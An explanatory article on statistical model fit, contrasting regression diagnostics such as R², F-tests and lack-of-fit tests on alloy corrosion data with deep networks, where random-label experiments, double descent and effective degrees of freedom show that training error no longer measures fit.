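# Why the fit of deep learning models is harder to assess than that of linear regression, and what practitioners use instead

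## How fit is judged in linear regression

The fit of a statistical model is how well the model agrees with data. Linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, has a standard set of numbers and plots for judging fit, and statistical software prints most of the numbers with every regression. Practitioners can compute several of the same numbers for deep neural networks, the models behind image recognition and chatbots, but the numbers lose most of their meaning because a large network can reproduce its training data perfectly and still predict badly. Practitioners instead judge a network mainly by its errors on data kept out of training.

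The word "fit" has two meanings that people often confuse. *Strength of fit* is how much of the variation in the outcome a model accounts for. *Goodness of fit* is whether the model's form adequately describes the process that produced the data. A straight line can have the right form but account for little of the variation because the outcomes are noisy, or account for nearly all of it but have the wrong form because the points lie on a gentle curve.

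### Least squares and R²

A linear model has the form

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

where y is the outcome, the x's are the inputs (or predictors), the β's are unknown coefficients and ε is noise, the part of the outcome that the inputs do not determine. A residual is the difference between an observed outcome and the value the model gives for it. The method of least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. A formula gives the answer directly, and unless some predictors duplicate others there is only one answer.

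The textbook chapter *Testing for Lack of Fit* uses data on 13 specimens of a copper-nickel alloy with differing iron content. The specimens spent 60 days in sea water, and the experimenters recorded the weight each lost to corrosion, in milligrams per square decimetre per day. The least-squares line is loss = 129.79 − 24.02 × iron content.

| Iron (%) | Measured losses | Value on the line | Residuals |
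|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 127.6, 130.1, 128.0 | 129.5 | −1.9, +0.6, −1.5 |
| 0.48 | 124.0, 122.0 | 118.3 | +5.7, +3.7 |
| 0.71 | 110.8, 113.1 | 112.7 | −1.9, +0.4 |
| 0.95 | 103.9 | 107.0 | −3.1 |
| 1.19 | 101.5 | 101.2 | +0.3 |
| 1.44 | 92.3, 91.4 | 95.2 | −2.9, −3.8 |
| 1.96 | 83.7, 86.2 | 82.7 | +1.0, +3.5 |

Squaring the residuals and adding them up gives the residual sum of squares, RSS, which is 102.9. The total sum of squares, TSS, does the same for the distances between the thirteen outcomes and their own mean, and comes to 3,396.6. It is the squared error of someone who ignores the iron and predicts the average loss every time. R² compares the two:

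R² = 1 − RSS/TSS = 1 − 102.9/3,396.6 = 0.97

So the line removes 97% of the squared error that the plain average leaves. That is strength of fit, and R² measures nothing else. Shalizi (2015), in *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, a lecture for statistics students, shows why by working out the value that R² approaches as data accumulate. For a true straight line with slope β₁ and noise variance σ², it is

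β₁² Var(x) / (β₁² Var(x) + σ²)

R² depends on the slope, the noise and the spread of the inputs. More noise pushes it towards 0 even when the model is correct, and a wider spread of inputs pushes it towards 1. Clay Ford tested the effect of spread in the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* by simulating 100 points from a straight line with added noise. With the same line and noise, R² was 0.94 when the inputs ran from 1 to 10 and 0.15 when they ran from 1 to 2. The mean squared residual was 0.647 both times.

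R² can also be high when the model is wrong. Shalizi simulated outcomes that follow the curve (x − 1)², with noise that grows along with the curve, and fitted a straight line to them. Both the straight line and the assumption of constant noise were wrong, but R² was still 0.745.

Shalizi concludes that R² is never any help, but Korn and Simon (1991), in *Explained Residual Variation, Explained Risk, and Goodness of Fit*, treat it as an estimate of "explained risk", with a penalty when the model fits poorly. They define explained risk as how well the inputs to a correctly specified model distinguish differing outcomes. This seems the fairer view, but R² can be interpreted this way only once something else has established that the model's form is right. The penalty cannot establish this, because an R² of 0.7 may come from a correct model of a noisy process or a wrong model of a less noisy one.

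### Degrees of freedom and the significance tests

Adding a predictor never lowers R², since a coefficient of zero would leave the predictions as they were and least squares settles for zero only if nothing does better. Adjusted R² allows for this by dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left in it. With n observations and p coefficients (counting β₀),

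adjusted R² = 1 − [RSS/(n − p)] / [TSS/(n − 1)]

For the alloys, with n = 13 and p = 2, the adjusted R² is 0.967. The adjustment discourages adding useless predictors, but it doesn't correct for a wrong functional form.

The residual standard error, √(RSS/(n − p)), is the typical size of a residual in the units of the outcome, here 3.06 milligrams. If the form of the model is right, its square estimates the noise variance σ². If the form is wrong, the estimate is too high because it includes the line's systematic errors as well as the noise. The lack-of-fit test checks for this excess.

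The F-test compares the model with a flat line, which would mean that iron has no effect. Its statistic is the reduction in squared error per added coefficient, divided by RSS/(n − p), and for the alloys it equals 352. If iron had no effect, a value that large would occur about once in a billion experiments. A t-test deals with a single coefficient and divides the estimate by its standard error, which here gives −24.02/1.28 = −18.8. With one predictor the two tests are equivalent, and F = t². With several predictors, the t-test on one of them checks whether it adds anything to a model that already contains the others.

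As Shalizi points out, both tests assume that the true relationship is a straight line with well-behaved noise, and check only whether the line's slope differs from zero. A tiny p-value therefore doesn't show that the model is right, though people often read it that way. In his simulation with the curved data, the least significant of ten thousand F-tests had a p-value of around 10⁻³⁵. A tilted line did fit better than a flat one, as the tests indicated, but it was still badly wrong.

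### Looking at the residuals

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four invented data sets of eleven points each, now known as Anscombe's quartet. In all four the inputs average 9 and the outcomes 7.50, the least-squares line is y = 3.00 + 0.500x, and R² is 0.67. Adjusted R², the residual standard error, F and t depend on the same few sums, so they agree as well (t for the slope is about 4.2 each time). On a plot the four have almost nothing in common:

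- The points of one set scatter loosely around the line, as the model requires.
- Another set lies on a smooth curve.
- In another, ten points lie on a different straight line and a single outlier drags the fitted line away from them.
- In the last, ten of the eleven points have the same input, so the eleventh fixes the slope by itself.

Anscombe complained that statisticians had learned to think that "actually looking at the data is cheating" (introduction reprinted in Cherry, *Anscombe's Four Simple Linear Regression Data Sets*).

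With one predictor, a plot of the raw data is enough to judge the fit. With more, analysts usually plot the residuals, which are what remains after subtracting the model from the data, against each predictor and against the fitted values. If the model has the right form, the residuals are noise and show no pattern. The statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also recommends plotting residuals against variables that the model leaves out, such as the temperature of the laboratory or the day of the measurement. NIST's *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part* gives an example in which the residuals from a quadratic fit to thermocouple data follow a strong cycle and cover about fifty times the range of those from a flexible smoothing method, even though the quadratic looks reasonable before its residuals are plotted.

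The alloy data show slight signs of this problem. Both specimens with 0.48% iron lie well above the line, both with 1.44% lie below it, and both with 1.96% lie above it. But with only thirteen points, it is hard to be sure by eye.

### The lack-of-fit test

The experimenters tested more than one specimen at some iron contents, which settles, or nearly settles, whether the line fits. Any function of iron content gives the same prediction for two specimens with the same iron content, so the line cannot explain any difference between their measurements. Statisticians call this variation *pure error* and use it to estimate the noise without relying on the model.

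The lack-of-fit test splits the RSS accordingly. One part is the squared distance of each outcome from the mean of its own group of repeats. The other is the squared distance of the group means from the line. With c distinct inputs, the test statistic is

F = [Σ nᵢ(ȳᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (c − p)] / [ΣΣ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (n − c)]

where ȳᵢ is the mean of the nᵢ outcomes at input i and ŷᵢ is the value on the line. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* gives the reasoning. The denominator averages out to σ² whether or not the model is right. The numerator averages out to σ² plus a term that grows with the distance between the true mean outcomes and the line, and that term vanishes only if the line is correct. A ratio near 1 is therefore what a correct line should produce.

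For the alloys, pure error accounts for 11.8 of the residual sum of squares of 102.9, with 6 degrees of freedom, and lack of fit accounts for the other 91.1, with 5 degrees of freedom. The ratio of their mean squares is 9.28, with a p-value of 0.0086. Repeated measurements have a standard deviation of about 1.4 milligrams, while the line has a residual standard error of 3.06. The model therefore fails the lack-of-fit test, the only test in the set that checks its form, despite an R² of 0.97 and an F of 352.

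*Testing for Lack of Fit* advises checking that the repeats are independent specimens before looking for another curve. Several readings of one specimen would make the noise look too small and a decent line look bad. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is true, because there may be too little data to reveal its flaws. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* adds that no single test gives as much information as the residual plots do.

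A model can have an R² of almost 1 and still have the wrong form. NIST's *Case Study — Pontius Data* uses 40 readings from a load cell, a device that measures force by how far it bends, with two readings at each of 20 loads. A straight line gives an R² of 99.9989%, which the software prints as 100.0%, but the lack-of-fit statistic is 214.75 and the residuals trace a clear curve. How good a fit has to be depends on the use. Adding a squared term cuts the average error from 0.00183 to 0.00016, about a factor of eleven, which matters a good deal when calibrating an instrument. For predicting share prices, according to the case study, a model that explained just over half the variation would make money.

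Pure error also limits R². Because repeats at the same iron content differ, no function of iron content can achieve an R² above 99.7% on the alloy data. The remaining 0.3% estimates the noise floor, the error that even the best possible predictor using these inputs would make.

### What the tools take for granted

Judging fit requires many more observations than coefficients. The alloy line has two coefficients for thirteen observations, which leaves plenty of residual variation to examine. *Testing for Lack of Fit* also tries a sixth-degree polynomial, with seven coefficients for seven distinct iron contents. The curve passes through every group mean and has the highest R² possible for these data, 0.9965, but it drops sharply at around 1.7% iron and then rises steeply, which is implausible for a corrosion process. When a model has as many coefficients as observations, the residuals are all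 zero and the fit can't be tested. The statistical software JMP omits its lack-of-fit report in that case, and also when no two observations share the same inputs.

The coefficients have to be identifiable, meaning that different coefficients give different predictions. If someone enters the iron content twice, once in percent and once in parts per thousand, infinitely many pairs of coefficients give the same predictions, so neither coefficient has a single true value that a t-test could test.

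Judging fit also requires a stated model of the noise, because that model determines how large a statistic would be by chance. The exact F and t distributions hold if the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), has the same variance everywhere, and is independent of the inputs and across observations.

Finally, each coefficient has to use up exactly one degree of freedom, which is why n − p appears in nearly every formula above. A fitted line always runs a little closer to its own data than the true line does, and in least squares with identifiable coefficients, the number of coefficients determines exactly how much to correct for this. The correction rests on a theorem about least squares, so it need not hold for other ways of fitting.

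### Neural networks, training and loss

A neural network is also a function with adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A network with many layers is *deep*. Without the nonlinear function, a single unit is a linear regression, and so is a stack of them, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The nonlinear functions allow a network to represent complicated relationships. Large language models have billions of weights or more.

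No formula gives the best weights. Training starts from random ones and improves them bit by bit with *gradient descent*. A *loss* measures how bad the current predictions are on the training data. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The training algorithm repeats this many thousands of times, usually computing the slopes on a small random batch of examples each time. Two runs that start from different random weights generally end at different weights. Practitioners choose the size of the network, the step size and when to stop, and all of these affect the result.

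When the outcome is a quantity, the loss can be the mean squared residual, as in regression. When it is a category, such as the animal in a photograph or the next word in a text, the network assigns a probability to each possibility. The usual loss is then *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what occurred. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the right answer gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605, so confident mistakes add heavily to the average. For language models, cross-entropy is also called log-perplexity. It is closely related to least squares. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability density is a constant plus a multiple of its squared residual, so minimising one minimises the other.

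A network can have a very low loss on its training data and still predict poorly on new data, so practitioners split their data before training. Gradient descent fits the network to the *training set*. Practitioners use the *validation set* to make choices, such as which of several networks to keep or when to stop training, and hold back the *test set* until the end to estimate the final error. JMP's *Model Validation* gives the common shares as 50–80% for training, 20–50% for validation and 0–30% for testing, so some people evidently use no test set. When data are scarce, the same examples can be used for training in one split and validation in another. *Evaluating Regression Classification Models* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the Tetherless World Constellation, a research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gives an example with a classic set of measurements on 150 iris flowers.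 It sets 15 aside for the test and divides the other 135 ten times into 100 for training and 35 for validation.

Validation and test sets are called *held-out data*. R² can also be computed on held-out data, but it can be negative there because the model was not fitted to those outcomes and may predict them less accurately than their mean would.

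## Why training error and parameter counts stop measuring fit

Even in linear regression, the usual measures of fit fail when the model has enough predictors. Suppose an analyst has 101 observations and 50 predictors that are pure noise. Each predictor still matches a little of the variation by chance, and with an intercept in the model the expected R² is the number of predictors divided by n − 1, or 50/100 = 0.5. Adjusted R², which corrects for degrees of freedom, averages 0, as it should for noise. If the analyst adds another 50 columns of noise, the model has 101 coefficients for 101 observations and can match every outcome exactly. R² is then 1, and adjusted R² is undefined because computing it requires dividing a residual sum of squares of 0 by 101 − 101 = 0 degrees of freedom.

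Training error and parameter counts stop measuring fit when a model is very flexible. Depth isn't the cause, because the same thing can happen in linear regression, which has no depth. A model is *overparameterized* if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, and *interpolating* if it reproduces every training outcome exactly, including the noise. Neural networks for image recognition are often both.

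### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured this flexibility by training networks on images with random labels, so that there was no relationship between image and label to learn. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained several standard networks on the true labels and on random ones, with the same settings for both. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

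| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

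Guessing gets 10% right when there are ten classes, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful. Yet their training accuracy matched, or nearly matched, that of the networks trained on true labels. Training accuracy also doesn't distinguish the good architectures from the bad ones, although their test accuracies on true labels range from 50% to 86%.

The result held in several variations of the experiment. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Networks still fitted the training set when the researchers kept the labels but scrambled the pixels of each image separately or replaced the images with random noise. When the researchers corrupted varying fractions of the labels, training error was zero at every level, while test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted,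 reaching the 90% expected from random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. The networks in the table have at least ten times as many.

*Regularization*, meaning techniques that limit overfitting, mostly did not stop the networks from fitting random labels. On ImageNet, the network still learned about 90% of the random labels with its regularizers on. AlexNet was an exception on CIFAR-10, where it failed to fit the random labels with weight decay, a regularizer that penalises large weights. Networks trained on true labels lost some test accuracy without regularization but still predicted far better than chance.

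### Whether training fit is evidence

These experiments support an argument that a deep network's fit to its training data is no evidence in its favour:

1. A good fit supports a model only if the fit would probably have been poor had there been no pattern to find.
2. Networks of this kind fit their training data perfectly even when there is no pattern to find.
3. So a perfect fit to the training data doesn't support the claim that such a network has found a pattern.

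A good fit is evidence of a relationship only if the model would probably have fit worse without one. Every significance test relies on this principle. The F of 352 for the alloy line is strong evidence that iron has an effect, because so large a value would almost never occur if it had none. But a deep network can reach 100% training accuracy whether or not its inputs are related to the labels.

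The claim that networks can fit anything rests on experiments, and it has limits. It concerns the final training error. The networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, by a small constant factor, so the speed of fitting carries some information. The finding also depends on repetition, since the networks began to fit the random labels only after several passes through the training set. A network that sees most of its examples only once, as large language models generally do in their main phase of training, has little chance to memorise an example before the training program records the loss on it. The running training loss of such a network is close to a loss on new data, so the argument against using training error has much less force.

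Networks can fit random labels when trained by the ordinary procedure. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why this rules out defending training error on the grounds that only the models gradient descent can reach matter, and that these are a small part of what a network could represent. If the reachable set were small, it would contain no model that fits a random labelling, and training error on those labels would be high.

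Classical learning theory guarantees that training error will probably be close to the error on new data, whatever process generates the data. The guarantee depends on the *capacity* of the class of models, which is roughly the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and for large networks it is too loose to be informative. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply bad predictions. The theorem covers the worst case over all possible sources of data, and a highly flexible class may still do well on the sources it is actually used on, as the true-label columns of the table show. A perfect training fit therefore doesn't show whether a network will predict well or badly.

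Label noise is another reason to ignore the training error of an interpolating model. Suppose the labels are partly random, so that even the best possible classifier errs on 10% of cases. An interpolating classifier then has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least 10%, so the generalization gap, the difference between the two, is at least 10 percentage points no matter how much training data there is. In ordinary regression the gap closes as data accumulate, which is why people got used to treating the training error as a slightly optimistic estimate of the true error.

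A perfect fit might still be informative under an extra assumption. Many researchers think that gradient descent tends to pick a simple model from those that fit the training data, and that simple models predict well. In linear regression, it provably converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the second claim, that simple models predict well. The classical theorems connect good prediction to the limited capacity of a class of models, and they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model. An individual model's simplicity also depends on the notation used to describe it, because a function with a short formula in one notation can have a long one in another. They conclude that "simpler models predict better" is a substantive assumption about the data, and that calling it Occam's razor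 makes it look like a general principle.

If the assumption holds for some kind of data, a network's perfect fit to that data is informative. But training error can't show whether the assumption holds, and the obvious way to check is to test such networks on new data.

### Nothing left in the residuals

The residual diagnostics used in regression also fail for an interpolating model, because its training residuals are all zero. Plotting them against the fitted values, or against any variable the model left out, gives a flat line at zero. These plots would look the same for the Inception network with 86% test accuracy and the one with 10%.

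Statistics that summarise residuals also stop being useful when the model fits the training data exactly. The residual standard error becomes √(0/(n − p)), which is undefined when p = n and zero when p > n, even though the data are still noisy. Adjusted R² is formally 1 when p > n because the residual sum of squares is zero, but dividing by a negative number of degrees of freedom is meaningless. The F-test has the same problem because it divides by the same estimate of the noise.

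Repeated measurements still provide an estimate of the noise, because even the most flexible model cannot remove the pure error. But they cannot test a model that passes through the mean of each group of repeats, like the sixth-degree polynomial for the alloys. The lack-of-fit part is zero for every such model, whether it behaves sensibly between those points or swings wildly.

### Optimism and degrees of freedom

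Training error is too low, so the natural remedy is to calculate the shortfall and add it back. In the 1980s, Bradley Efron found a formula for the shortfall that applies to any fitting method. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) use it in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* to show exactly where the remedy stops working.

Let yᵢ be the training outcomes, with independent noise of variance σ², and let ŷᵢ be the fitted values. Imagine collecting a fresh outcome yᵢ* at each of the same inputs. *Optimism* is the expected squared error on the fresh outcomes minus the expected squared error on the training outcomes. For a single observation the difference is

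E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² − E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = 2E(yᵢŷᵢ) − 2E(yᵢ*ŷᵢ) = 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The squared terms cancel because yᵢ* and yᵢ have the same distribution. The fresh outcome played no part in the fit and is independent of ŷᵢ, so E(yᵢ*ŷᵢ) is just the product of the two means, and what remains is the covariance. Averaging over the n observations gives Efron's formula:

optimism = (2σ²/n) × df, where df = Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/σ²

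The quantity df is the model's *effective degrees of freedom*. It is large when the fitted values closely follow the outcomes, including their chance errors. The derivation holds for any fitting method, even if the model has the wrong form.

For least squares the definition gives back the ordinary parameter count. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X is the table of inputs with one row per observation and one column per coefficient. Each covariance is then σ² times a diagonal entry of H, so df is the sum of the diagonal, or trace. A trace doesn't change when the factors inside it are rotated, so

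df = tr[X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ] = tr[(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX] = tr[I] = p

because the last matrix is the identity with p rows. This is the theorem behind the n − p of the regression formulas. The alloy line has p = 2 and n = 13, and the repeated specimens put σ² at about 1.97, so its optimism is 2 × 1.97 × 2/13, or 0.6. Its mean squared residual is 7.9. New specimens with the same iron contents should therefore have a mean squared error of about 8.5, and this holds even though the line failed its lack-of-fit test. Scores for choosing between models, such as AIC and BIC, also charge for each parameter, though they need further assumptions.

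For an interpolating model the calculation is shorter still. Every fitted value equals its outcome, so every covariance is σ² and

df = nσ²/σ² = n

The answer is n for every interpolating model, regardless of how many weights it has, how it was trained or how well it predicts. It is the same for an Inception network trained on true labels and a polynomial that oscillates wildly between the data points.

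### The same inputs or new ones

Efron's formula is still correct for interpolating models. Their training error is 0 and their optimism is 2σ², so their expected error on fresh outcomes is 2σ². Half of that comes from the noise in the fresh outcomes, and the other half from the noise in the training outcomes, which the model fitted exactly. However, this is the error at the same inputs as in training, which statisticians call fixed-X error. It suits an experimenter who will test more alloys with the same seven iron contents. The user of an image classifier wants to know its error on new photographs. This is random-X error, where both the input and the outcome are new draws from the source of the data.

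Prediction error at the training points (fixed-X error) can differ greatly from prediction error at newly drawn points (random-X error). Suppose the outcomes are pure noise, with mean 0 and variance 1, observed at 1,000 points spread over the interval from 0 to 1. A function that equals the observed outcome within a band one millionth wide around each training point, and 0 everywhere else, has a training error of 0. For fresh outcomes at the same points, its expected squared error is 2, twice the noise floor. But the bands cover only a thousandth of the interval, so a new point drawn uniformly from it almost always falls outside them, where the function gives the best possible prediction. The random-X error is therefore 1.001.

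The example assumes a function that already has the right answer between the spikes. Real methods have to learn it from the noisy data, and some do. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work on linear regression with very many inputs in which the interpolating solution splits into a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that absorbs the noise with little harm to prediction. Patil and colleagues state more generally that when an interpolating model generalizes well, the excess of its random-X error over the noise floor goes to zero as data accumulate, while its excess fixed-X error remains at σ². Such interpolation is usually called *benign overfitting* or *benign interpolation*. Depending on the inputs, the excess random-X error can instead settle at some positive value or grow without limit.

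With few inputs and smooth functions, fixed-X and random-X error are nearly equal, so classical statisticians had little reason to distinguish them. The gap between them grows as the number of coefficients, p, approaches the number of observations, n. Patil and colleagues use a known formula for a correctly specified linear regression with Gaussian inputs, in which random-X error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)). The next table compares it with the training error, σ²(1 − p/n), and the fixed-X error, σ²(1 + p/n), for n = 100, with all values in multiples of the noise variance, σ².

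| Coefficients | Training error | Error at the same inputs | Error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.0 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 99.0 |

With 98 coefficients, a correction based on fixed-X error estimates prediction error at about twice the noise variance, but the error at new inputs is 99 times the noise variance.

### Double descent

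The table suggests that a model with more than 100 coefficients would predict very poorly, and textbooks long taught something similar. They drew prediction error as a U-shaped curve that falls as a model becomes flexible enough to capture real patterns, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In many cases, though, the error peaks around the point where the model can first interpolate, then falls again. This pattern is called *double descent*, a name that Mikhail Belkin and colleagues popularized in 2019.

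Patil and colleagues show this with ordinary linear regression. They simulated n = 100 observations of an outcome that depends on 300 features, partly in a nonlinear way, with noise of standard deviation 0.4. They ranked the features by the size of their true coefficients and fitted a model to the top p features for each p from 1 to 300. They ran the simulation 500 times, measuring random-X error on 1,000 new points each time.

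Up to p = 100 the method is ordinary least squares. Test error first falls, because the most important features come first, then rises sharply as p approaches 100. When p equals n, exactly one set of coefficients fits every outcome. Some of these coefficients are usually huge, because certain combinations of the features hardly vary in the sample and fitting the noise along those directions takes very large coefficients. These cause large prediction errors on new inputs.

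Beyond p = 100, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and this example uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. The smallest solution with 150 features cannot be larger than the smallest with 120, because the coefficients on the extra 30 can be set to zero. As features are added, the fit spreads the noise over many small coefficients, and prediction error falls again. The best model had more features than observations. Some of the improvement here comes from the real information that the added features carry about the outcome.

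The classical degrees of freedom rise in step with p until p = 100 and then stay at 100, even as the error falls from its peak to its minimum. They must stay constant because every interpolating model has a fixed-X error of 2σ², so fixed-X error cannot have a second descent. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) suggest this as one reason why statisticians, who mostly studied fixed-X error, did not come across double descent earlier.

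### Generalized degrees of freedom

The number of weights is a poor measure of how flexible a model is. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the extreme example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α, and infinite capacity. Several groups have therefore tried to replace the count with measures based on how a fitted model behaves.

One approach keeps the classical definition and computes it by experiment. *Generalized degrees of freedom*, which Jianming Ye introduced in 1998, measure how far each fitted value moves when someone nudges the corresponding outcome. An outcome that can only be 0 or 1 can't be nudged, so Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip labels instead:

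1. Pick a small number k of the n outcomes at random, swap their 0s and 1s, retrain the network and record all its fitted probabilities.
2. Do the same with outcomes not yet flipped, until each has had its turn.
3. Repeat the whole cycle N times.
4. For each observation, regress its recorded fitted values on its recorded outcomes. The slope shows how closely the fit follows that outcome. The sum of the slopes is the estimate.

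They tried this on simulated data, including outcomes that had no relation to the inputs. With 200 observations, two yes/no inputs and ten hidden units, a network has 41 weights but only 3.7 generalized degrees of freedom, because two yes/no inputs have only four combinations and the network can give at most four different predictions. With eight continuous inputs and ten hidden units, a network has 101 weights and 178 degrees of freedom, and stronger weight decay lowers that to 116. The number of weights can therefore be more than ten times the degrees of freedom, or only a little over half.

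Another estimate, the difference between the log-likelihood on the training data and in cross-validation, gave 404 for the network with 178. That is more than twice the number of observations, and the standard error was far larger. Generalized degrees of freedom are steadier. They need no estimate of prediction error, and they remain well defined when the model is wrong.

But these networks are tiny, with one hidden layer of two to ten units, and were trained on at most 1,000 observations. Even so, with k = 20 and N = 100, a single data set of 200 observations requires 1,000 retrainings, and one simulation setting with one flip at a time required two million in total. If a network takes a day to train, 1,000 retrainings on the same machine take almost three years. The result would also be predictable for a network that can fit any labels, because it would fit the flipped ones too, making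 every slope 1 and the sum n. Faster computers would not change this result, because the measure concerns the same inputs as in training.

### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Patil and colleagues change the definition so that it refers to new inputs. Their starting point is another way of reading the classical measure: a model has d degrees of freedom if its optimism equals that of a least-squares regression with d coefficients. They keep the comparison and replace fixed-X optimism with random-X optimism, which is random-X error minus training error. The random-X degrees of freedom of a model are the d that solves

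random-X optimism/σ² = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

The solution always lies between 0 and n − 1 and differs between interpolating models. In a second version, the model is first trained on pure noise, which excludes errors caused by the model having the wrong form. In the example with 300 features, this version peaks at p = 100 and then falls, so by this measure the models with the most coefficients are simpler than the one with 100.

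However, they are not very simple. An interpolating model has zero training error and a prediction error of at least σ², so the left side of the equation is at least 1. For n = 100, this makes d at least 38. Any model that memorises 100 observations therefore counts as equivalent to a regression with at least 38 coefficients, even if its predictions are as accurate as possible.

Computing the measure requires the prediction error, from cross-validation or held-out data, and the noise variance. Patil and colleagues consider the noise variance at least as hard to estimate as the prediction error, and suggest using the error of the best available model in its place. The equation is then quick to solve, though the second version requires an extra round of training on noise. The measure is useful for describing very different models on one scale, but it is of little use for checking fit, because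 computing it already requires the error it would help to predict. A lower value also does not necessarily indicate a better model. In a simulation that favoured ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, the best ridge model predicted better than the best nearest-neighbour model but had many more degrees of freedom.

### Counting parameters at new inputs

Curth and colleagues avoid the need for a prediction error. They consider *smoothers*, methods whose prediction at any input is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and count

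effective parameters = n × (average over the chosen inputs of the sum of squared weights)

Averaging the k nearest neighbours, for example, gives each of their outcomes a weight of 1/k. The squared weights add up to 1/k, so the count is n/k. An interpolating regression, at each training input, puts a weight of 1 on the outcome recorded there and 0 on the rest, so the count is n, as before. At new inputs, the weights spread out and the count can be much lower. The calculation requires the smoothing weights and a sample of new inputs, but not their outcomes or any retraining.

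They used the count to re-examine the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, which mostly used 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In each experiment, they found that the horizontal axis joined two ways of adding parameters. With trees, Belkin's group first let a single tree grow more leaves. When it could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-grown trees. Test error follows a U or simply falls when parameters are added in only one of these ways, and the peak appears where the experiment switches from one to the other. Switching earlier moved the peak or removed it. In linear regression, the switch happens automatically at p = n. From there on, the smallest-coefficient solution is equivalent to compressing the features into n combinations, without using the outcomes, and fitting n coefficients to those. Extra features improve the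 combinations but don't increase the number of fitted coefficients.

When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against effective parameters at new inputs, the double descent curve became U-shaped in all three cases. This is good evidence that the raw parameter count was the wrong axis for these methods. They deliberately left out deep networks, whose predictions are not generally a weighted sum of training outcomes with weights that one can read off. The effective parameter count is also related to test error by construction. It is based on the sum of the squared weights, and for fixed weights, that sum times the noise variance σ² is the variance of the prediction. Since this variance is a component of test error, the two axes partly measure the same quantity.

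Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that both measures for new inputs are defined in terms of prediction error, which makes double descent disappear by construction. They also show that both measures behave unexpectedly in simple cases. For instance, neither rises consistently with the degree of a polynomial.

### Similarity of features

Their own measure ignores errors altogether. Training changes a network's prediction for an input by changing the weights, and the slopes of the prediction with respect to all the weights form a long list of numbers, the input's *feature vector*. If two inputs have parallel vectors, any small change to the weights that moves one prediction moves the other as well, so the model cannot treat them separately. If the vectors are at right angles, it can. The feature-similarity complexity is

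1 − average of cos²(angle between the feature vectors of two inputs)

The measure is 0 when all inputs move together and close to 1 when nearly all of them can move independently. Feature vectors are fixed in a linear regression but change during training in a network, so Allerbo and Schön average the measure over the training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduced the loss more.

This is the only one of the four measures that they could apply to ordinary neural networks without retraining them many times or first estimating their prediction error. It compares every pair of inputs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of inputs, though a random subsample is usually enough. For a deep network, the vectors are the main computational burden, since each has as many entries as the network has weights, and the calculation has to be repeated during training.

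When test error is plotted against feature-similarity complexity for the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, double descent remains for regression on random features and for random forests, which are averages of many trees. It disappears for neural networks, because the larger networks are *less* complex by this measure than the smaller ones. The starting weights may explain the second descent in one of the original experiments. Belkin's group started each small network from the trained weights of the previous one but started the large networks from random weights, and error fell again exactly where the procedure changed. Allerbo and Schön used random starting weights throughout for photographs from CIFAR, and test error still showed a double descent when plotted against the number of hidden units, but not against feature-similarity complexity.

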